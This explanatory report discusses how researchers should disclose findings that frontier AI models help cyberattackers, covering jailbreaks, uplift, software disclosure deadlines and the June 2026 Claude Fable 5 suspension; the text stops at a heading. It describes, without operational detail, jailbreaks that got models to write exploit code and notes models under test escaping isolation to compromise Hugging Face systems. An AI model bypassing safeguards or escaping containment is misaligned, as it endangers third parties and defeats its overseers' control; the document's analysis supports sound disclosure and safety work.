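# Disclosing research that shows frontier AI models help cyberattackers

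## What does it mean to say that a model helps attackers, and who needs to know?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. They can write and review software, so they can also find the errors that let intruders in. Researchers outside the companies that train these models test them for this ability. Sometimes the researchers find that a model will give information or code that would really help in a cyberattack, and they have to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when.

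For decades, software security has handled such decisions through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The customs for AI models are still forming. In June 2026, a single report by Amazon researchers led the US government to restrict Anthropic's newest model, which then went offline for more than two weeks.

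### Dual use, safeguards and jailbreaks

Nearly everything a model can do in security is dual use, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. For example, both a bank's engineers and would-be thieves search the bank's code for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the same capabilities can help people find and fix flaws at a new scale, or steal credentials and speed up attacks.

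A developer therefore cannot just block everything related to cybersecurity. In a post on what its classifiers block, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited use covers ransomware and other malware. High-risk dual use covers writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) and penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test a system's defences). Low-risk dual use covers finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign use covers installing patches and reading logs. For the high-risk group, legitimacy depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission, which a prompt seldom proves.

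A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, limit who gets access, and review usage for signs of abuse. They also run safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any they classify as dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the product sent certain risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic gave a small number of trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, for defensive work. What the model can do therefore depends on whether it is used with the safeguards most people encounter.

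Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that annoys legitimate users but lets fewer dangerous requests through.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, typically by wrapping a forbidden request in other text that tricks the model into answering. Some jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks, though definitions vary in how much they require. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "universal" when the same added text works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. The testing nonprofit FAR.AI uses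 it for an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. A researcher who reports a "universal" jailbreak should probably say which definition she is using.

No developer claims to have eliminated jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. CNAS explains that a model learns the line between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, and that line is always approximate. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, which they call OpenAI's flagship, to help with cyberattacks.

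### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is the ability a model adds to what an attacker could already do with available tools and information, which together set the baseline. The simplest measure of uplift is the attacker's chance of success with the model minus the chance without it, but uplift can also be a gain in speed or a drop in the skill required. A successful jailbreak may therefore give an attacker no uplift. If a model explains how to flood a website with junk traffic until it fails, for example, the attacker gains little, because black-market services already sell such attacks.

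The answer then depends on what "without it" means. One option is to compare people who have AI with people who have none. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind, run by the research institute RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Researchers gave 157 participants a set of hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools and half without. On the easiest attack chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

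Those results are already hard to apply to current systems. The trial used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with their safeguards on, and half the participants with AI access encountered refusals. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a stronger model would help someone who had bypassed its classifiers.

A developer also can't judge whether a particular jailbreak matters by comparing it with no AI at all, because attackers today can turn to other models. Anthropic includes comparable public tools, even weaker models, in the baseline. It illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library; the flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell that month, when the example assumes no other tool could, would have provided a large uplift, but the same finding today would provide none because every scanner detects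 the flaw.

Under this rule, one company's careless safeguards make another company's failures look smaller, at least if jailbroken competitors count as tools "already available". In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same set of publicly documented attacks against four leading models. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which implied a cost above $14,200. If an attacker can use a poorly guarded model, bypassing a well-guarded one adds little for tasks the first can already do, but it may add a great deal for tasks the first can't.

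The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The Forum's draft rating scheme of November 2026 uses the kind of baseline Anthropic prefers, one that moves as tools improve, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). The draft is open for comment until 21 December.

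Saying only that a model "gives uplift" is thus close to meaningless. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists what such a claim should specify, including which actor the model helps, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes, what human work remains, and whether the same capability also strengthens the defence. Reliability belongs on the list too. If a model reports twenty flaws and only two are real, someone still has to identify those two, and a novice usually can't.

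### Three kinds of finding

People use "the model helps attackers" for at least three different discoveries, and a different party can act on each.

When a researcher gets a model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked, the finding is about the safeguard, and the developer is the one who can fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. After the Amazon report, Anthropic had an improved classifier ready within about two and a half weeks of the government's order. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that failures can carry over from one model to another, so more than one developer may need to make fixes.

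An evaluation with the safeguards off or reduced tests what the model could do for someone who had got past them all. Benchmark results give a rough idea of what models can now do in that case. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* notes that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting flaws. But a high score does not show which real attacks become easier. For that, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to write out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, and to state their assumptions.

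A model that helps attackers is working as built, so there is no bug to patch. The developer instead has to decide whether to strengthen its classifiers, narrow the release, or perhaps delay it. Ideally, it makes that decision with government evaluators who can test the model without its safeguards, such as UK AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Outsiders can seldom run such tests unless the developer gives them access. The tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that models it was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

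The third discovery is a real, previously unknown flaw that a model has found in someone else's software. Only the maintainer, the person or organisation responsible for that software, can repair it. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models for security, describes tests in which models attack real systems instead of practice targets. In one test, a model combined several flaws in a mobile device to reach private information. Irregular is now reporting its initial findings to the affected vendors, much as it would if a person had found them.

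The usual terms don't clearly distinguish these cases. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" for any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, and "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. It defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same way; safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. An email with the subject line "vulnerability found using Claude" could be about a vulnerability in Claude, in a web server, or in both.

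### One transcript, two findings

A single test can reveal both a flaw in a model's safeguards and a flaw in other software. Suppose a researcher is testing a model whose safeguards should make it refuse to hunt for obscure flaws or write exploits. After she rewords her request, the model reads the source code of a popular web server, identifies an error that nobody has reported, and writes a short program that uses it to take control of the machine. She runs the program against her own server, and it works.

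The researcher's transcript shows that the model's safeguard failed, which the developer needs to know, and that the web server has a vulnerability, which its maintainer needs to know. The developer can train a new classifier and put it in front of its hosted model for every user at once. The Fable 5 case suggests this takes days or weeks. The maintainer has to write, test and release a patch, and then thousands of administrators have to install it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the traditional software embargo, the agreed period of silence while the vendor works on a fix, lasts a few months. Even releasing the patch carries some risk, because attackers can study it to work out what it repairs.

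The bypass and the error in the web server need separate fixes. If the developer blocks the bypass, the web server is still open to anyone who finds the error by other means. A patch from the maintainer protects the web server, but the bypass still works, and the next person can use the model to attack a mail server.

The baseline also affects the two findings differently. Suppose three older, freely available models find the same error without a jailbreak. The finding about the safeguard then matters less, perhaps not at all, but the finding about the web server is more serious, if anything, because more people could already know about the error.

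### Who has a stake

The researcher wants the problem fixed. She normally also wants credit, the freedom to publish and some assurance that nobody will sue her or close her account, since probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. She may not know where to report the problem. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers were unaware of the reporting channels that exist. A third-party researcher is anyone who tests a model but does not work for its developer. This includes lone academics and also staff of a rival company, which may have its own reasons to welcome bad news about the model.

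Developers want to hear about findings early and in detail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers also have a motive to rate findings as less serious, because a company that advertises strong safeguards is embarrassed when someone bypasses them. Both writers work for organisations on the researchers' side of this relationship, but the incentive is clear even without their argument. Developers also have a reason not to overreact. Anthropic says its new Fable 5 classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

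Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google host models and sell access to them. They lose sales if a model is withdrawn, and a successful attack may harm their customers. Providers can stop offering a model, but the developer controls its safeguards. Some providers also build their own models, so they can end up distributing and testing a competitor's model.

The maintainer, which may be a large company or a few volunteers, needs the location of the error, a way to reproduce it, and time to fix it. An account of how someone got past the model's refusals is of little use for this.

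Governments test models, run systems that attackers target, and can restrict a model's release. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process that takes in reported jailbreaks, reproduces them and judges how dangerous they are. Anthropic quotes the US government's position that disclosing software flaws serves the national interest "in the vast majority of cases".

Defenders, the people who keep other organisations' systems running, want models that will help them look for flaws, but they don't want attackers to have the same help. These aims conflict because the first favours looser safeguards. Defenders also need to hear about a flaw in time to protect themselves, often before a patch exists.

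A model can help attackers even if it makes mistakes. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* discusses GTG-1002, a real campaign in which humans picked the targets and AI then carried out much of the attack. The model sometimes reported flaws that did not exist, and its output needed checking, but Irregular still judged the help tactically useful.

The details that recipients need from a report would also help an attacker. To repair a safeguard, the developer has to reproduce the bypass, which requires the prompts, the exact model version and the route of access, since the same model may be available through a website, a programming interface and another company's product. The maintainer needs the details of the error and would like the exploit. Government evaluators may need the whole transcript to check whether the researcher or the developer is right about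 the danger. If the researcher leaves these details out, the recipients may dispute the finding or repair the wrong thing. But an attacker with the transcript would have a working method for misusing the model and a working break-in for every unpatched copy of the web server, and each additional reader makes it more likely that the report will reach an attacker before the repairs are done.

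## What do the disclosure rules of software security require?

Software researchers were arguing about how much to reveal about security flaws, and to whom, long before language models existed. Many software vendors wanted researchers to stay quiet at least until a patch was out, and preferably after that as well. Supporters of full disclosure published everything immediately, often on a mailing list called Bugtraq. They thought that users had a right to know what they were running, and that vendors tended to ignore a flaw until it embarrassed them. Coordinated disclosure grew out of this dispute as a way to give the vendor time to respond before publication without letting it block publication.

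### From an unwritten rule to a written one

*RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (June 2000) was the hacker rain forest puppy's attempt to put a compromise in writing. Vendors kept telling him that he had never given them a chance, or that he had broken some unwritten standard for how many days' notice they should get. He promised to follow his own rules and left everyone else free to ignore them. According to a copy on the wiki of ILIAS, an open-source learning platform, a researcher could publish after five working days without any communication from the maintainer. The researcher was supposed to help the maintainer reproduce the problem and to consider waiting longer if there were good reasons. In *RFPolicy v2.0* (October 2000), rain forest puppy described the new version as less strict about time and stricter about communication.

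The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, set a fixed deadline instead. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October it would publish flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits. Under RFPolicy, by contrast, the discoverer alone decided whether to include scripts or exploit tools, as Shepherd (2003) noted in *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?*, quoted in a history of disclosure from the University of Fribourg.

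Under RFPolicy, a slow vendor that kept talking and had good reasons for the delay could hope to keep a flaw private for a long time, whereas under CERT/CC's policy the disclosure date stayed fixed unless the vendor negotiated a new one.

For years, people usually called this kind of compromise "responsible disclosure". Microsoft introduced the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" in 2010, according to TechTarget's *What is a vulnerability disclosure and why is it important?*, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later adopted it. Many practitioners prefer the newer term because it describes people working out a plan together without judging the researcher. The older term implies that anyone who publishes before the vendor is ready has behaved irresponsibly, even if the vendor ignored her for a year, and it suggests no obligation for the vendor.

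The new term, "coordinated disclosure," did not end the argument, partly because people use it differently. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, describes it as the belief that the vendor should always set the disclosure date, and presents deadlines as the alternative (Google Project Zero, 2019). CERT/CC calls its own process coordinated but has a deadline. Under the broader definition, which includes publishing at an agreed deadline, most of Project Zero's work also counts as coordinated, although the vendor has little say in the deadline.

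### One flaw from report to publication

CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to two questions. Anyone who knows about a flaw keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

Suppose a researcher has a working exploit for an unreported error in a popular web server. On day 0, she sends a report to the maintainer's security address and to nobody else. In it she identifies the affected version and the location of the error, lists the steps that trigger it, and gives the date on which she plans to publish. Project Zero works the same way, and by default it refuses requests for a copy of the report from organisations affected by the flaw.

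The maintainer should then acknowledge the report, commonly within 24 to 48 hours according to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*. If the maintainer doesn't answer, the researcher can warn the maintainer and publish, or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. According to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time. If it takes the case, it tries to reach the vendor and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt to make contact.

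Next, the maintainer follows the researcher's steps on its own copy of the server to see whether the error is real. The two sides may disagree. When a vendor says it won't fix something, Project Zero treats it as an ordinary bug that needs no secrecy and publishes the details immediately, so a vendor can't dismiss a report as harmless and also ask the team to keep it secret.

If the error is real, the maintainer writes and tests a patch. Project Zero often suggests one. Its researchers have seen first attempts that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability, so it helps to let the reporter check the patch before release.

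The finding is under embargo during this time. In *vulnerability embargos are dead*, jericho (2026) counts a couple of dozen people inside one company who may see a single report before anyone outside hears of it, including developers, the security team, the managers of both, and possibly executives, lawyers and compliance staff. In open-source projects, the fix may also be visible as soon as a developer adds it to the public code. Project Zero treats a public source patch as usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw, even if nobody labels it as a security fix.

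When the patch is ready, the maintainer releases it with an advisory, a notice that tells users which versions are affected and what to do. The flaw also gets a CVE record, a uniquely numbered entry in a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The researcher publishes her technical account either with the advisory or after a delay that gives users time to install the patch.

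Two international standards cover how a company should handle reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 says that a company should offer a clear way to report flaws, publish a policy that tells reporters what to expect, acknowledge reports, keep reporters informed, and issue advisories that users can act on. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the company's internal work, which includes verifying the report, developing and testing a remedy, releasing it, and watching for problems afterwards. Neither standard sets a deadline for producing a patch, so a company could follow both and still take a year. The people who find flaws and the coordinators who help them set the deadlines.

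### The deadlines now in force

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the same 45-day limit it had in 2000. CERT/CC may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the fix requires changing an established standard. CERT/CC also recommends that both sides treat any published time limit as a starting point for negotiation.

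Project Zero's 90-day limit is longer, but the team is less willing to negotiate. When Google (2015) extended the deadline to the rest of the company, it called 90 days middle-of-the-road. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allowed 120. In 2020 Project Zero tried publishing at 90 days regardless of when the patch came out, and Willis (2021) then announced "90+30". Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw patched on day 47, which Project Zero published on day 77 after giving users 30 days to install the patch. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, Project Zero published then, unless the vendor could promise one within a 14-day grace period.

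Many people still associate Project Zero with that policy, but it ended on 13 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The team now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, with or without a patch. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. If the vendor needs 47 days to produce a patch, Project Zero would publish the details on day 90 at first, on day 60 from February 2027, and from January 2028 on day 30, which is 17 days before the patch exists.

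Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the team's reasons, which all concern language models. Attackers can find flaws faster, and different people are now more likely to find the same flaw during an embargo. Attackers can also turn a patch into an exploit so quickly that waiting a month after the patch to disclose the flaw protects hardly anyone. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

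Three exceptions remain. Project Zero may publish early if someone else has made the details public or if the vendor asks it to. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting fall under a separate Google policy with a seven-day limit. (Under the old rules, a vendor could request three more days.) Hardware flaws may still get extra time, as they occasionally have before.

Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software, and it is also tightening its rules for disclosing what it finds. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the disclosure deadline for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027 will fall from 90 days to 30 for those of high or critical severity, and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic will keep its seven-day deadline for flaws under attack and will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing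 full technical details. Under Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the company will try to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days. These rules generally don't apply to flaws that outsiders report in Anthropic's own products.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead leaves disclosure timelines open-ended by default, because the company expects its models to find more complex flaws that take longer to repair. OpenAI reserves the right to publish when that serves the public interest.

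| Policy | Usual limit | Flaw already under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, negotiable | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely patch | 7 days |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days, patched or not | 7 days |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days, patched or not | 7 days |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days, patched or not | 7 days |
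| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 | 7 days |
| OpenAI | None by default | None stated |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a worse flaw should have a shorter deadline. Project Zero thinks it shouldn't, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That seems incomplete, since the expected harm depends on both. Its practical reasons are stronger. The team says it reports only fairly serious flaws anyway, and a deadline that depends on severity gives a vendor a reason to dispute the rating. Anthropic accepts that risk and generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree.

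Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced in July 2025, Project Zero also publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice gives the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. It is mainly for companies further down the supply chain. A chipmaker may have repaired its driver while the phone makers that use it haven't yet put the repair into their own updates, a delay Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that knows a report exists can at least ask the chipmaker about it. Willis acknowledges that the notices may bring unwelcome attention to vendors with nobody downstream, but he argues that attackers learn almost nothing from hearing that a product has a flaw, since all complex software has flaws.

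### Why have a deadline at all?

Vendors need deadlines because someone besides the vendor and the researcher may already know about a flaw, or may soon find it. Otherwise the vendor could take its time. In May 2026 The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* described a security researcher, Himanshu Anand, who reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. It is unknown how many others found the flaw and didn't report it.

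Deadlines also give vendors a reason to hurry. Before Project Zero existed, its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. By July 2025, after years of deadlines, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws Project Zero reported to them before the team made those flaws public. This before-and-after comparison is Project Zero's own, and vendors may have improved for other reasons. The team also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports at the expense of those without a deadline.

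The economists and information-systems researchers Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang looked for better evidence in records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information company. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) examined how disclosure affected the time vendors took to release patches. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, which in a study of waiting times normally means that on any given day a disclosed flaw was about 2.4 times as likely to get its patch as a similar undisclosed one. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and they responded more slowly when CERT/CC was not handling the case. The team published a later version in a journal as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*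 (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010).

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted the team's figures for 2001 to 2003, questioned the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. Its plot shows how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws went without a patch, but this comparison can mislead if the two groups differ in other ways. For example, if researchers tended to report the most severe flaws privately, private reporting would look fast because vendors patch severe flaws faster anyway.

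The study is probably still the better guide, but it covers the software industry of more than twenty years ago. It also compares disclosure only with no disclosure, so it can't show whether 30 days works better than 90.

Vendors have objected to deadlines all along. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* quotes Microsoft's Chris Betz, who complained that Google's insistence on its deadline felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" and that customers were likely to suffer. Project Zero introduced a grace period for cases like this, such as a vendor whose monthly patch was due two days after the deadline, but has since abolished it.

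The current objection to disclosure deadlines is that maintainers receive too many reports. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects that already work to a 90-day maximum, writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that their processes are "bursting at the seams". In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will eventually burn out and give up. A deadline helps when a vendor could patch sooner but doesn't bother, and is much less useful when a volunteer is already working through a hundred reports.

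On 3 November 2026, the main page of Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 fixed reports. Vendors had fixed 19 of them within 30 days and 36 within 60. At that pace, a 30-day limit would have exposed two thirds of these flaws before a fix was ready. The share would probably have been smaller in practice, because these vendors were working to a 90-day limit and some may have used the time because they had it. Six more flaws had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those were in Google's own Pixel phones and Android software.

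Even Anthropic has found its existing 90-day limit hard to enforce. When it announced the shorter deadlines, it also gave maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed that limit.

### Spectre, Meltdown and the problem of many vendors

An embargo is harder to keep when dozens of companies have to fix the same flaw. Spectre and Meltdown, the best-known case, were processor design flaws that could let a program read memory it shouldn't have been able to access. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The chipmakers couldn't fix them alone, because operating systems and web browsers also needed changes, and cloud providers had to update huge numbers of machines. The embargo expanded to include Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Project Zero's list of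 exceptions records a delay of 216 days for the two flaws, more than twice its normal limit.

Many people who needed to know about the flaws got no advance notice. CERT/CC, the obvious choice to coordinate the disclosure, learned about them when the public did. So did US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, along with smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its attention to security. They had to start work after the details were public, while the largest companies had been preparing for months.

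The embargo ended about a week early. Linux developers work in the open, and outsiders noticed that they were rushing through a large change to how the system separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs. On 2 January the news site The Register reported that Intel chips had a serious design flaw. Google and the other companies published the next day.

It is hard to say which companies the chipmakers should have told before publication, because telling more companies meant more people who might leak the secret, but customers of any company left out would be unprotected on the day of publication. The case fits well with Project Zero's objections to sharing reports under embargo, which are a greater risk of leaks, slower patches, and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

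Telling fewer people and shortening the embargo would have helped with leaks, but neither stops others from finding a flaw independently. In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributions, the groups that package Linux for users, over a flaw he called Dirty Frag. The Decoder reports that the embargo lasted only hours, because other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it before any distribution had a patch ready.

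### What the rules take for granted

These rules assume that a flaw has an identifiable owner who can receive the report and has the authority to act on it. The owner is easy to identify in the web server example. Spectre and Meltdown had many owners, and a flaw in a shared technical standard may have no single company in charge of it, which is one reason CERT/CC allows itself to change the disclosure date in such cases.

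The rules also depend on the software's owner being able to reproduce the flaw. The owner follows the researcher's steps, sees the same failure, and later repeats the steps to check that the patch worked. Project Zero sets its deadlines on the assumption that its reports meet its standards of reproducibility, and accepts that vendors may treat poor reports differently. Anthropic's new policy excludes AI-discovered flaws that no human has reviewed.

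The rules also require that a fix be possible. A deadline puts useful pressure on a vendor only if the vendor can act before it expires. Programmers can fix most software errors by changing the faulty code. But Spectre and Meltdown affected processors already inside customers' computers, so the repairs mostly worked around the hardware. Project Zero now asks vendors to plan for protective measures other than patches in case a serious flaw is about to become public.

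Finally, users must be able to install the fix. An office laptop may install it overnight, but a hospital device or a power station's control system may have to wait months until it can be shut down safely. Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for software this hard to update. Even for ordinary consumer products, the date a vendor releases a patch is a poor guide to when users are safe. For 46 of the 57 fixed reports on Project Zero's tracker, the date the first user's device received the fix is unknown.

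## What happened after Amazon's researchers tested Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night, Amazon's researchers had got past its safeguards, Amazon's chief executive had told the US Treasury Secretary about it, and the model was offline worldwide. By comparison, the usual deadline in software security is seven days, even for a flaw that attackers are already using.

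Much of the evidence about that week comes from unnamed people who had a side in the dispute. The best evidence would be the Amazon researchers' own report, but *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) described it as not public, and Amazon does not seem to have published it since.

### From the release to Jassy's call

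Anthropic had some reason to expect a smooth release. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and that the government did not object.

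Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report about a more recent quarrel. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. (A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.) According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report gave officials an occasion to do what some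 of them already wanted to do.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 within two days of its release. They presented a security review as ordinary repair work, which got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. It is unclear whose idea the tests were. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, treats the question as open but cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

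It is also unclear exactly when Amazon told Anthropic. On 15 June, Kahn (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *‘Fix this code’* that the date of first contact was still unknown. Three days later, also in Fortune, Herrera and Nolan wrote that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic, before the government heard anything. They gave no time and did not attribute the claim to anyone, although they cited two people familiar with Amazon for what happened next.

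According to those two people, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy brought up the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June, during a scheduled call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent directly, which he did the same day. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those from other companies.

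Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share an urgent report about a national security threat. The two accounts could both be true if the night-time calls followed the scheduled call in the other account, but they give quite different impressions of how alarmed Amazon was. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, has not clarified what happened. A spokesperson told GeekWire only that it is not uncommon for governments to ask a large cloud provider for advice on security risks, and that Amazon doesn't share details of those discussions.

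Axios also reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. GeekWire, citing Axios, counted Amazon as one of the five. Neither outlet named the others. It is unclear whether those companies had tested Fable 5 themselves, and six separate findings would be much stronger evidence than a single finding that the other five had heard about.

### The 90 minutes

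Accounts conflict most about Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials had spoken with Anthropic for hours early that day and failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials tried for nearly 24 hours.

An Anthropic source gave Axios a different account, in which the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, cited a national security threat without further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that nobody in government had mentioned a national security threat before that. These accounts are compatible if the morning's conversations were about a jailbreak that officials had not yet called a national security threat. The claim of "nearly 24 hours"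 is harder to reconcile, because Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the formal order arrived before 5:30 p.m. on Friday. For that figure to be right, officials would have had to contact Anthropic almost as soon as Jassy was off the phone.

Reports also differ on when the 90 minutes began. If they began with the 1 p.m. call, they ended at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the order. Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the order. However, The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* puts the start at 5:20 p.m., when the order arrived, which would make the deadline 6:50 p.m. The earlier time is probably right. The Decoder cites Axios for part of its account, and Axios added details to its story after publication, so The Decoder may have worked from an earlier version.

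The start time affects how Anthropic's conduct looks. If the countdown began at 1 p.m., Anthropic let an informal deadline pass and the government responded with a legal order. If it began at 5:20 p.m., Anthropic obeyed a legal order about three hours late, since users lost access at around 10 p.m.

The two sides seem to agree on what they were arguing about. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Politico reported that Amodei called the bypass narrow and that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. A fix that afternoon was unrealistic because the improved classifier took weeks, so in practice officials were asking Anthropic to withdraw its newest product over a finding the company considered minor.

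### The export control order

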